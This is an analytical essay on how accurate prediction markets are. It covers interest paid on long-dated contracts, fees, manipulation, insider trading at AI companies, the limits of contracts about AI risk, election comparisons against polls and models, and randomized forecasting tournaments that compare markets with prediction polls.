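Exchanges have started paying interest to deal with this, Kalshi in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. By early 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. In the five-year example, 3.25% interest would narrow the range from 8–26 cents to about 10–14 cents if the price stayed flat. The exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, though, so a trader who pays $500 for contracts that then fall to $250 earns interest on only $250. The range may also be wider than the comparison with bonds suggests. For a trader who would otherwise earn 10% a year in the stock market, it is about 7–37 cents even with interest.

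When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no contract longer than about a year and a half had paid interest for its full term, so the study used simulated traders. In each of 400 markets, ten copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, received private evidence about an event with a true chance of 5% or 95%. They could buy contracts or put their money in a safe or a risky investment. Moving settlement from four days to two years added only 0.72 points of pricing error, whereas theory predicted about 6. Paying interest removed about 83% of this added error and raised the share of wealth in the market from 17% to 62%.

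By the bond calculation, a contract on a 5% event two years away could trade anywhere from about 5 to 12 cents, but the simulated prices stayed close to the true probability. One likely reason is that each simulated trader started with 200 random draws from that probability. That is far better evidence than anyone has about AI catastrophe, so the simulation is a poor reason to trust a ten-year AI contract, though it makes a good case for paying interest.

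### Fees and thin markets

Fees widen the range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct. In the bond example without interest, a fee of 2 cents a contract would widen that range from 8–26 cents to about 6–28 cents.

The gap between bid and ask has a similar effect, and it matters most at low probabilities. On the same Polymarket page, the contract for an Anthropic valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion showed 7%. The bid was 3.2 cents and the ask 11.1 cents, so the market was consistent with any probability from about 3% to 11%, a more than threefold range.

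Thinly traded markets can also be inaccurate. Six days before the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House races, which drew less than $250,000 in total. Crane and Strumpf found that their prices had a Brier score of 0.241 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than always forecasting 50%, while a poll-based forecasting model scored a better 0.192. The exchange did well in the heavily traded presidential contests that same month, so a venue's reputation doesn't automatically extend to all of its contracts.

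Reported volume can overstate how much trading there was. Some totals count each trade twice, once for the buyer and once for the seller. Traders can also inflate volume by trading with themselves through two accounts, which puts no money at risk and adds no information. A better measure of depth is how much someone would have to spend now to move the price by, say, five points.

### Large traders and manipulation

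In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that someone was probably manipulating the price. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known. A confident trader and a manipulator have the same effect on the price at first.

How long the effect lasts depends on how quickly other bettors update their views. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market in which bettors receive a noisy signal of public opinion at each step and blend it with their previous view. With the default settings, a typical bettor gives the previous view 30% of the weight, so an error of 10 points shrinks on average to 3 points after one step and 0.3 after three. A very stubborn bettor who gives it 90% would still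 be off by about 3.5 points after ten steps.

In these simulations, a rich trader with a mistaken view could move the price only temporarily. The size of the shift depended on the trader's share of the money and how mistaken they were. The shift lasted longer when other bettors learned slowly or copied the market price. Real elections have a steady supply of polls to correct such errors, but long-run AI risk has nothing similar, so I expect distortions to last longer there.

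Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on how much one person can bet, but limits also keep out people who would correct a wrong price. PredictIt, a small political exchange, allowed each trader only $850 per contract in 2016. Registered Democrats there placed 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%, a stronger partisan pattern than Crane and Strumpf found on Kalshi. Whether a limit helps depends on how much the largest traders know compared with the rest, which outsiders usually can't tell.

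### Insider trading on AI companies

Many contracts about AI companies depend on facts that employees learn first. WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. According to Slashdot's repost of the report, *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023. They included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. This suspicious pattern doesn't establish who placed the bets or what they knew.

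In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million using company data. Fortune (2026) reports that the bets were on search trends. Google told Axios that the information came from a tool available to all employees, so very many employees could have traded on it.

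Insider trading can improve a forecast at other traders' expense. Suppose a contract on a product launch trades at 20 cents, and an employee who knows the launch is tomorrow buys until the price reaches 80 cents. Anyone who only reads the price now has a much better forecast. The people who sold to the employee lose, on average, what the employee gains.

Other traders then protect themselves, which makes the market worse. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and one order in ten comes from someone who knows the answer, while the rest are equally likely to be for Yes or No. When an order to buy Yes arrives, the chance of the event rises to 55%. A dealer who sells Yes for less than 55 cents will lose money on average, and by the same reasoning so will one who buys it for more than 45. The fear of insiders alone creates a 10-cent gap between the buying and selling prices, even when no insider is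 trading.

A sudden price move just before an expected AI release may be worth taking seriously as a policymaker, because it may reflect inside information. Such information is less helpful over longer horizons. An AI company's staff may know next week's launch date, but none of them has inside information on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050.

### What AI contracts cover

The Information reports that markets about AI products have become common on Polymarket and Kalshi. The contracts in the cases above and another from October 2026 show what these markets usually measure.

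| Subject of the Polymarket contract | Price or money involved | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's valuation at its public offering | $319,365 traded across all ranges by early November 2026 | Whether the company's systems are safe |
| OpenAI's browser launch | $309,486 bet by 13 new accounts | What the product can do and what harm it might cause |
| Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 | Over $16,000 in profit for one new account | Whether the change in leadership affected safety |
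| Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of October 2026 | 40% on 10 October | Why training stops, and for how long |

An exchange needs events that it can settle from public evidence, preferably soon, so contracts naturally cover launches and valuations more than loss of control. A contract on human extinction also couldn't pay anyone who bet on it correctly, because they would be dead.

The contract on a training pause comes closest to AI risk, but it's unclear whether a higher price means more risk or less. Anthropic might pause because it had found something dangerous, or as a precaution that made an accident less likely. In *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026), the financial site 24/7 Wall St. told investors in AI infrastructure that the number was too high to ignore because the bets involved real money. The article took the number from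 a Polymarket social media post and gave neither the amount bet nor the rules for settling the contract. Without those rules, a reader can't tell whether stopping a single training run for a day would count.

### Before quoting a price

1. Look up the volume for the exact outcome. The Anthropic page showed $319,365, but only $67,976 of that was for the range that traders thought most likely.
2. Write down the bid and the ask. If the price on display is a last trade, find out when it happened.
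3. For any contract more than a few months from settlement, use the formula above to work out which true chances fit the price. If the exchange pays interest on that contract, reduce the bond rate by about that amount.
4. Read the settlement text and compare it with the risk of interest, using the checks in the previous section.
5. See who holds the largest positions, where the exchange makes this public. A price that depends on one account is mainly that person's forecast, and a burst of bets from new accounts may be inside information.

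A quotation for the most likely Anthropic range would then read "63 to 68 cents on 4 November 2026, with about $68,000 traded."

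## What elections show about markets, polls and models

Most of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from elections. Elections are settled on known dates, and pollsters and modelers cover the same races, so researchers have been able to compare the methods directly for decades. Which method proves more accurate depends a good deal on how each researcher adjusts the polls before comparing them.

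### Iowa prices against 964 polls

The Iowa Electronic Markets, the small academic exchange from the previous section, sell two kinds of election contract. One pays $1 if a candidate wins. The other pays a cent for each percentage point of the vote the candidate receives, so a price of 52 cents is a forecast of 52%. In 2008 Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the vote-share prices with 964 polls from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The market was closer than the polls to the final result 74% of the time, and it was also more accurate when the election was over 100 days away.

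The 964 comparisons share only five outcomes, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. If polls overstate one candidate throughout a campaign, that one error can make the market more accurate in hundreds of comparisons. Each comparison also uses a single poll, which has sampling noise, and an average of that week's polls would have been harder for the market to beat.

The same year, Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien raised the more basic objection that Berg and her coauthors had compared market forecasts with polls that had not been converted into forecasts. A July poll measures how people would vote in July, while a July price is a forecast of the November result. Early leads usually shrink, and traders know to allow for this, but the raw polls were not adjusted for it.

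### Turning a poll into a forecast

The conversion uses past elections to work out how much of a lead tends to survive:

1. Pick a point in the campaign, such as 100 days before the vote. For each past election, record a candidate's average share in the polls at that point and the share the candidate finally won.
2. Fit a straight line through these pairs. Its slope, b, is the fraction of a lead that usually survives to election day.
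3. Shrink the current lead by that fraction to get a predicted vote share.
4. Measure how far past results typically fell from the line. This typical error, s, turns the predicted share into a chance of winning.

For a two-candidate race, with shares in percent, the last two steps are

$$\text{predicted share} = 50 + b\,(\text{poll share} - 50)$$

$$\text{chance of winning} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{predicted share}-50}{s}\right)$$

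Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The formula assumes the line passes through 50%, so a tied poll predicts a tied vote. The values of b and s in this example are invented, but they move in the usual direction as the vote approaches.

| | 100 days before | The day before |
|---|---|---|
| Poll share | 55% | 55% |
| Fraction of the lead that survives (b) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
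| Predicted share | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Typical error (s) | 3 points | 2 points |
| Chance of winning | 80% | 99% |

A common mistake is to base s on the poll's published margin of error, which covers only random variation in who was sampled. With a margin of 3 points, or a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the 100-day poll would imply a 95% chance of winning instead of 80%.

Suppose the candidate gets 52% of the vote. The raw poll was off by 3 points and a market price of 52.5 cents was off by half a point, so the market would win in Berg's tally. But the converted poll also gives 52.5%. When Erikson and Wlezien made this kind of correction for the same five elections, poll-based forecasts beat both the vote-share prices and the winner-take-all prices, the latter because traders had overestimated trailing candidates' chances.

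The correction relies on little data. Presidential elections come every four years, so even half a century of polling provides only about a dozen pairs of numbers for step 2, and a researcher who fits the line to the same elections used for the test will make the polls look more accurate than they are. Modern forecasting sites work with many more state and district races, but their results can still differ a fair amount because they average the polls and calculate the odds in slightly different ways (Rakich, 2026, *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts*). Just before the 2026 midterms, the forecast chance of a Democratic Senate majority ranged from about 50% at The Economist to 82% at Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin (Morris, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*).

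People still compare polls with markets without converting vote shares into probabilities of winning. Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025), in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?*, conclude that Polymarket was superior to polling in 2024. They treat Polymarket prices and poll averages as two sources of data on the probability that Donald Trump would win, but the polls estimated his share of the vote. They also mention that Polymarket had Trump at 95% before midnight on election day, but by then traders could watch the votes being counted.

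### Correcting the prices as well

Market prices also need to be corrected for the favorite-longshot bias. If contracts priced at 80 cents have won 90% of the time, an analyst should read 80 cents as a 90% chance. David Rothschild corrected both polls and prices for the 2008 presidential and Senate races, state by state, and found that the markets were more accurate, mostly early in the campaign and in uncertain races.

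This doesn't quite contradict Erikson and Wlezien. They studied the national vote, which pollsters measure constantly, while many states get few polls, so traders can add more information there. The races Rothschild studied also all ended on the same night, so a single national swing could have favored the markets in many of them at once.

Vaughan Williams and Reade (2016), in another paper called *Forecasting Elections*, used a wider sample of 19,277 poll readings from 394 American elections, along with prices from three exchanges. They corrected the polls for bias and still found that the markets' errors varied least. Market forecasts improved as the vote approached, expert opinion was as accurate early as late, and polls seemed to get worse. This decline in the polls is odd because earlier research had found early polls less reliable than late ones. The late polls may have looked worse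 because pollsters reach many minor races only in the final weeks.

Markets and polls are also not independent. Vaughan Williams and Reade cite work suggesting that information passes from polls to prices. In a later study of betting odds going back to 1880, Erikson and Wlezien found that prices add no information once polls are available. But before scientific polling began in the 1930s, the odds predicted elections nearly as well as polls did afterward.

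### Asking voters who will win

Andreas Graefe compared expectation surveys, which ask people who they think will win, with other forecasting methods. In 89% of 217 surveys between 1932 and 2012, most respondents picked the right presidential winner. Over the last 100 days of the seven campaigns from 1988 to 2012, vote-share forecasts based on these surveys had errors 51% smaller than those of polls published the same day and 6% smaller than those of prediction markets.

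The 51% partly reflects the same problem, because Graefe used past elections to convert the share of people who expected a win into a share of the vote, then compared the result with polls that had not been adjusted in this way. The 6% is the fairer comparison, and over seven elections it is closer to a tie than a win. That is still impressive, since the question costs almost nothing to add to a survey.

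### Three exchanges and three percentages

By 2024 traders were betting billions of dollars on elections, and researchers could compare exchanges. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 contracts from the last five weeks of the presidential campaign. They report that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

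These figures count how often the price was on the right side of 50%, which is not a proper score. A contract at 51 cents counts the same as one at 99 cents. Suppose two exchanges each list ten contracts, and the favorite wins nine times on both. If the first priced its favorites at 95 cents and the second at 55, both are 90% accurate, but their Brier scores on the 0 to 1 scale are 0.09 and 0.21. An exchange that lists coin flips and prices them perfectly will be right only half the time.

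The percentages also depend on what each exchange lists. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), a summary of the study by a colleague, explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket had many niche contracts, on things like an exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a certain word. Suppose all three exchanges were equally good, with 95% accuracy on who would win and 60% on niche questions. They could still produce the published ranking:

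| Made-up share of contracts about who wins | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 93% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 20% | 67% |

After Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of contract, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, although PredictIt remained more accurate than both. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, still uses the unadjusted ranking to argue that the most visible platform was the least accurate.

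Their evidence on price differences is more useful to someone who has to quote a market. The same contract traded at different prices on different exchanges, and the prices did not always move together. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract did not add up to $1. Not every gap offered a risk-free profit, because fees can exceed the small ones. Even so, a market probability such as 60% is incomplete without the name of the exchange.

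### What one presidential race can prove

Crane and Strumpf calculated daily Brier scores for the 2024 forecasts over Kalshi's first month of election trading. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the national race, four exchanges without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which had an $850 limit and ranked first on Clinton and Huang's measure, had the worst score of the markets at 0.219. Three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

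Each score can be converted into the constant daily forecast that would have earned it. A 59% chance for Trump would have scored 0.168, and a 57% chance would have scored 0.185. The models' scores correspond to about 50%. So the markets slightly favored Trump, who won, while the models' forecasts were about even. If Kamala Harris had won, forecasts of 57% to 59% for Trump would have scored 0.32 to 0.35, and the models would have beaten all of these exchanges.

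A month of daily scores doesn't change this, because each day's forecast was about the same election. Kalshi also beat the models in the seven battleground states, but these count for less than seven separate tests, because Trump won all seven and polls that miss in one state tend to miss in the same direction in others. The Senate races were more varied, and a trader who used a model's forecasts to bet against Kalshi's prices in those races would have roughly broken even.

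Crane and Strumpf also argue that traders need not resemble voters, and they have more evidence for this claim. Kalshi supplied the trading records, which is a reason for some caution, but the study also covers older markets. In New York's 1900 election market, all 80 bettors they could trace were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. New York's betting markets still picked the winner of nearly every presidential election between 1884 and 1940.

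The evidence that the busiest traders were the most skilled is weaker. Kalshi traders with more than 5,000 trades earned the highest returns of any group, but they had placed 64% of their money on Trump. Returns from one presidential election can't show whether these traders had good judgment or happened to back the winner.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and an argument over who deserved credit for predicting it began the next day. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, announced that market favorites had won 479 of the first 487 races, or 98%. Nate Silver answered that polls and models had also pointed to the results, and that the better models had done so earlier and with more confidence than the markets (Boniello, 2026, *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*).

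Mansour's 98% is again the share of contracts on the right side of 50%, this time in a country where most seats are safe. If those favorites traded at 98 cents on average, the markets were well calibrated. If they traded at 90 cents, only about 438 should have won, so the prices were too low. Silver's point about confidence has a similar problem, because in a Democratic landslide the forecast that favored Democrats most looks best.

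A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the race, then did better near election day "as forecasts and polling became stale." G. Elliott Morris, who runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, writes in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that the Times rated his model the most accurate over the whole cycle. Morris has an interest in that result, but he concedes that the markets were more accurate on individual races in the final days.

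He claims, based on his own analysis, that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi in forecasting control of both the House and the Senate on all 95 days from August on. But those 190 comparisons all concern one election, which the Democrats won, and FiftyPlusOne came out ahead because it was more confident in them than Kalshi every day.

Individual races provide more outcomes to compare. *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (Mark's Math, 2026) compared Polymarket's prices from the day before the vote with Silver's model in 415 House races. Polymarket scored slightly better, by about 1.5 standard errors, which is too small a difference to show which was more accurate. In 289 of the districts, the two scores were almost identical. The three largest differences were all in North Carolina, so the races were not independent tests, and the true standard error is probably larger.

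Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, compared its forecasters with Polymarket in 16 Senate races. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the superforecasters a score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better, assuming the Democrat would win the uncalled race in Alaska. A Republican win would have raised the scores to 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters lead in both cases, but the Alaska result changes either score by more than the 0.015 gap between them. Iowa, where they gave the Democratic winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%, accounts for about 40% of that gap.

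| Races scored (0 to 1 scale) | Markets | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 presidency, national race | 0.166–0.185 | Poll-based models, 0.241–0.252 |
| 2024 House, 24 thinly traded districts | 0.241 | FiveThirtyEight's model, 0.192 |
| 2026 House, 415 districts | 0.025 | Silver's model, 0.029 |
| 2026 Senate, 16 races | 0.101 | Superforecasters, 0.086 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, since the sets of races differ in difficulty.

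Another test of markets is whether they add anything to the polls. Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, collected the Kalshi and Polymarket prices for that year's primaries. Candidates priced at 75% won about 75% of the time, though the prices had a small bias toward long shots. But Yglesias found it hard to distinguish the markets' performance from that of simply believing the polls. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, the polls had Francesca Hong ahead and traders made her an overwhelming favorite, but she lost.

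### Brazil and the other misses

On 5 October 2026, the day after the first round of Brazil's presidential election, Polymarket gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 85% chance of winning the runoff and Kalshi gave him 82% (Petrov, *What Prediction Markets Say About Brazil's Runoff*, 2026). Both markets still had him near 80% before the vote on 25 October. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won with 51.79% of valid ballots, according to electoral court figures cited in EconoTimes' *FhantomBets Said Professional Traders Rated Lula's Runoff Chance at 30% to 40%* (2026).

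The polls had shown a near tie. Zhang Yaqi's *1300亿美元财富一日蒸发* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg column for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites one poll with Bolsonaro at 50.5% and another with the candidates level. If late polls typically miss by 2 points, the conversion formula implies that a candidate with an 80% chance of winning has an expected share of about 51.7%. The two polls averaged 50.25%, so traders were in effect assuming that pollsters had underestimated Bolsonaro by about 1.4 points. They assumed this because Brazil watchers were used to his family beating its polls. This time the polls had overestimated him by about 2 points, an ordinary error that was consistent with a toss-up.

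There were warning signs about the traders as well. Brazil had blocked access to both exchanges in April, so hardly any of the money came from people who could vote or talk to those who did. New York's bankers were unrepresentative too, but they lived in the country whose election they were betting on. Trading was also limited, with less than $32 million changing hands on Polymarket between the two rounds. A Polymarket trader known as FhantomBets said afterward that professionals had put Lula's chance at 30% to 40% and that casual bettors had inflated Bolsonaro's odds. If so, a Lula contract worth 35 cents was selling for about 20, and the professionals failed to correct the price, contrary to the marginal-trader hypothesis.

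One upset is weak evidence that betting markets failed, because an 80% favorite should lose one time in five. The title of The Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) says much the same. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), also lists upsets in Serbia and Wisconsin, with favorites as high as 90%. But if 50 elections each have an 85% favorite, seven or eight of those favorites should lose, and a list of upsets leaves out how many favorites won. The Journal adds that traders seemed to have been wrong about Israel's next prime minister, and that three days after the polls closed they still couldn't agree on who it would be.

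### What carries over to AI risk

The step of converting a poll into a forecast applies best to AI risk. Like a July poll, a rising benchmark score or a survey showing that most people worry about AI becomes a forecast only when somebody works out how such measurements have related to later events. Past years make this possible for next year's benchmark scores, but loss of control has no past cases from which to estimate b or s. The forecast depends heavily on these values. In the 100-day example, raising the typical error from 3 points to 10 lowers the chance of winning from 80% to 60%. Past elections can show which error is right, but two people who disagree about AI catastrophe may be using different values with nothing to check them against.

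AI contracts attract far less trading than presidential elections. Polymarket traders bet about $3.6 billion on the 2024 presidential race, more than 10,000 times the $319,365 bet on Anthropic's valuation in the previous section. An AI contract is closer in size to those for the 24 House districts where a model beat Kalshi. Clinton and Huang found that busier markets were no more accurate once they allowed for the type of contract, so thin trading may not be the main problem. But many AI contracts look more like the niche questions where prices did worst.

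The markets' late advantage in 2026 is also of little use for a question that runs to 2050. It appeared in the final days, when traders could react to news that the models had not yet included. Rothschild's results for 2008 are the best evidence of an advantage earlier in a campaign, but even that was only months before the election.

The most encouraging precedent may be election betting in New York before 1936, when bettors did well without scientific polls. They had a fixed date, a result that nobody could dispute for long, and earlier elections from which to learn whose bets to follow. Contracts on AI product launches have all three advantages, but contracts on AI catastrophe have none, so we can infer very little from election markets about how well traders would price catastrophe contracts.

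## What randomized geopolitical tournaments show

Kalshi traders, poll respondents and election modelers are different people, so when one method predicts an election better than another, the reason may be the people rather than the method. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a forecasting tournament on world affairs from 2011 to 2015. The winning team randomly assigned volunteers to markets and prediction polls, which made it possible to separate the effect of the method from that of the people.

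### How the tournament worked

Five research teams competed over four seasons of about nine months each. Every day they sent an independent evaluator a probability for each open question, on subjects such as the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project won. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best formulas outperformed the other teams by 40% and the plain average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%.

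The project also ran experiments inside the contest, using random assignment to test training, teamwork and "tracking", which meant grouping the best forecasters together (Mellers et al., 2014). Another experiment compared markets with prediction polls.

The tournament randomly assigned people to trade or to state probabilities. Both groups had the same questions, and the project compared the market price with the pooled forecast at the same time each day. The researchers explain in Scientific American that this let them trace differences in accuracy to their cause. Comparing public websites can't provide this kind of evidence. If Metaculus beat Polymarket on AI questions, the reason might be that more AI researchers use Metaculus, that its users skip questions they find hard, or that the two sites settle similar questions by different rules.

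The volunteers weren't typical of the public or of AI experts. All had at least a bachelor's degree, over 80% were men, and each took about two hours of tests before starting. Random assignment makes comparisons between groups of these volunteers fair, but a method that suits them might work less well for busy AI researchers who answer a survey once a year.

### Markets against prediction polls

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-led the project, says in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that in theory markets should always win. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) tested this with more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. One group traded play-money contracts in an auction market. The others stated probabilities, either alone or in teams of up to 15 who could discuss the questions. None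 of the groups consisted of superforecasters.

In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once a formula favored recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and extremized the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). A trader with fresh news can move a price at once, but a simple mean still counts a forecast that someone made two months ago and never updated. Favoring recent forecasts let the polls respond to news in a similar way. A website that shows the simple mean of its users' forecasts therefore can't cite this study as evidence that it beats a market.

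The polls' lead over the auction market was largest at the start of long questions, and the two were about equally accurate in the last few weeks. Comparing only final forecasts would miss this lead. Suppose a question stays open for 150 days, and the poll's Brier score is 0.06 better than the market's for the first 100 days and the same after that. The poll's average daily score is then 0.04 better, even though the two are tied in the last week.

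Team members could share information while traders worked alone, so the team polls and the market differed in more than how people reported their views. Teamwork seems to have helped, since the team polls were also more accurate than polls of people working alone. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives*, add that the project put great effort into its teams, which probably left them more motivated than the traders.

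### Superforecasters in markets and polls

The follow-up by Atanasov and colleagues (online 2024, print 2025) covers the 136 questions of the final season. It again compares markets with team polls, testing each with a large crowd of ordinary forecasters and a small crowd of superforecasters. These markets used an automated dealer instead of an auction. The Brier scores are on the 0 to 2 scale.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
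|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team prediction poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The gap of about 0.045 between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters is statistically significant, but the gap of 0.015 between markets and polls is not. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gap runs from a poll lead of 0.035 to a market lead of 0.005, so the data can't rule out a modest advantage for polls.

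The superforecasters did better than the larger crowd with less than a third as many people. The plain average of their forecasts scored 0.166, compared with 0.203 when the project applied its full formula to the larger crowd (lower is better). Two superforecaster teams, or 24 to 28 people, also beat the larger crowd in all ten random draws. Someone with a limited budget would therefore do better to recruit a few dozen proven forecasters than to enlarge the crowd or refine the formula. Finding such people from scratch takes a lot of work, though. The project had to score thousands of volunteers on hundreds of questions to identify them.

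Prices in the superforecasters' market tended to be too close to 50%, so its calibration error was more than twice as large as their poll's, although its discrimination was almost as good (0.43 against 0.44). The prices are easy to correct by extremizing them, or moving them away from 50%. Atanasov and colleagues did this by the amount that would have worked best the season before, which turns a price of 80 cents into a forecast of 86%. The market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, closing most of the gap to the poll's 0.156.

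The superforecaster column deserves more caution than the other one because the project didn't assign superforecasters at random. Most of the 107 returning superforecasters, who had held the title the season before, chose between the poll and the market themselves, and 85 of the 107 joined the poll. All 82 who had newly qualified by trading went to the market. Returning superforecasters therefore made up 61% of the poll but only 18% of the market. They had also scored better than the new ones in the previous season, so some of the poll's lead may come from its more experienced members.

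Talent may not explain the whole gap between the two columns either, because the project invited superforecasters to workshops at its own expense, and those in the poll worked together. Teamwork is unlikely to be the main reason, though. Superforecasters in the market traded alone and still had an advantage of 0.042 over ordinary traders, nearly as large as the 0.047 in the polls.

### Auctions and automated dealers

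Polls beat the market in the 2017 study but roughly tied with it in the follow-up, probably because the follow-up used a better kind of market. In the third season, the project randomly assigned about 1,300 traders to either an auction or a market with an automated dealer, and gave both groups the same 147 questions. The dealer market scored 0.211 and the auction 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, and the difference was significant. The dealer market didn't attract more trading. The median question had 74 traders in the dealer market and 80 in the auction, with about 300 orders in each.

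The auction did worst when a question was new. Its fitted score was 0.279 on the opening day, against 0.236 for the dealer market. Just before settlement, the fitted scores were 0.185 and 0.176.

The auction also tended to fall further behind the dealer on questions with few traders, as theory predicts, but this evidence is weaker. The auction's worst results relative to the dealer came from questions with fewer than 100 traders, but more than half of all questions had that few. The number of traders explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between the two.

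Polymarket and Kalshi are also auctions, but far bigger than the tournament's. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that such exchanges handle billions of dollars a month, but that roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting. An AI contract with fifty traders is much like the tournament's thinly traded questions, however busy the rest of the exchange is. An AI company or ministry that sets up an internal market for a few hundred staff should use an automated dealer.

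### How stable the rankings were

Prediction polls were better than markets at showing which ordinary forecasters were consistently good. Among people who stayed in the same system for two seasons, the correlation between one season's rank and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. At those correlations, someone at the 90th percentile of a poll would on average finish around the 65th percentile the next season, and a trader at the 90th percentile around the 58th. A lucky trader can reach the top of a market's leaderboard with a single large bet, while one question has only a limited effect on a forecaster's average Brier score.

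These correlations exclude the superforecasters. People who had earned that title by trading in markets went on to do as well in prediction polls as people who had earned it in polls. But only 21 of the newly promoted forecasters in that comparison came from markets, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

### Comparisons with intelligence analysts

The intelligence community also ran its own market. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that it opened on a classified network in 2010 and that participants traded in points. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding expired in 2020.

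Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared this market with traditional written analysis. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports as questions on the market. The reports gave their forecasts in words such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was off by 30 percentage points on average and the reports by 42.

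The market could have benefited from news published after the reports. To check this, Stastny and Lehner also asked the readers what each report implied in light of current events, but this reduced the error only to 39 points. The market was poorly calibrated, since only 4 of the 15 events given a probability of around 70% took place.

Mandel (2019) reanalyzed the data in *Too soon to tell* and found that the readers' own forecasts, made alone before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market's. The readers' Brier score was 0.194 and the market's was 0.188, apparently on the 0 to 1 scale. After reading the reports, they scored 0.150, which was better than the market's score, but not significantly. Mandel also suspected that the readers' estimates of what the reports implied partly reflected their own opinions, since the two correlated at 0.52.

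In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that any two forecasts of the same events will tend to correlate. A reader's opinions had an average correlation of 0.43 with that reader's own estimates of what the reports implied, and 0.26 with other readers' estimates. From this they concluded that bias explained only about 12% of the variance. They also argued that a report's accuracy should depend on what its readers take it to mean.

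Their answer deals fairly well with the charge of bias, but it doesn't explain why single analysts did as well as the market. The study may be better evidence against vague wording than for markets. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, readers of the same report disagreed by 50 percentage points or more about the probability it implied. Anyone comparing an AI risk report with a market price should ask the report's authors for a probability.

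A better-known claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. A Washington Post column made a version of it in November 2013. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, have since reported that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. But that method pooled superforecasters with ordinary forecasters, and there is no direct comparison between superforecasters and analysts. The column's source is unknown, and fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when it appeared. Atanasov and colleagues still repeat the claim that superforecasters beat analysts with classified access.

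The formula explains part of the 34.7%. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research, technicalities and Yagudin (2022) point out that the volunteers' own market did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The analysts might have improved just as much if someone had pooled their probabilities with the same formula.

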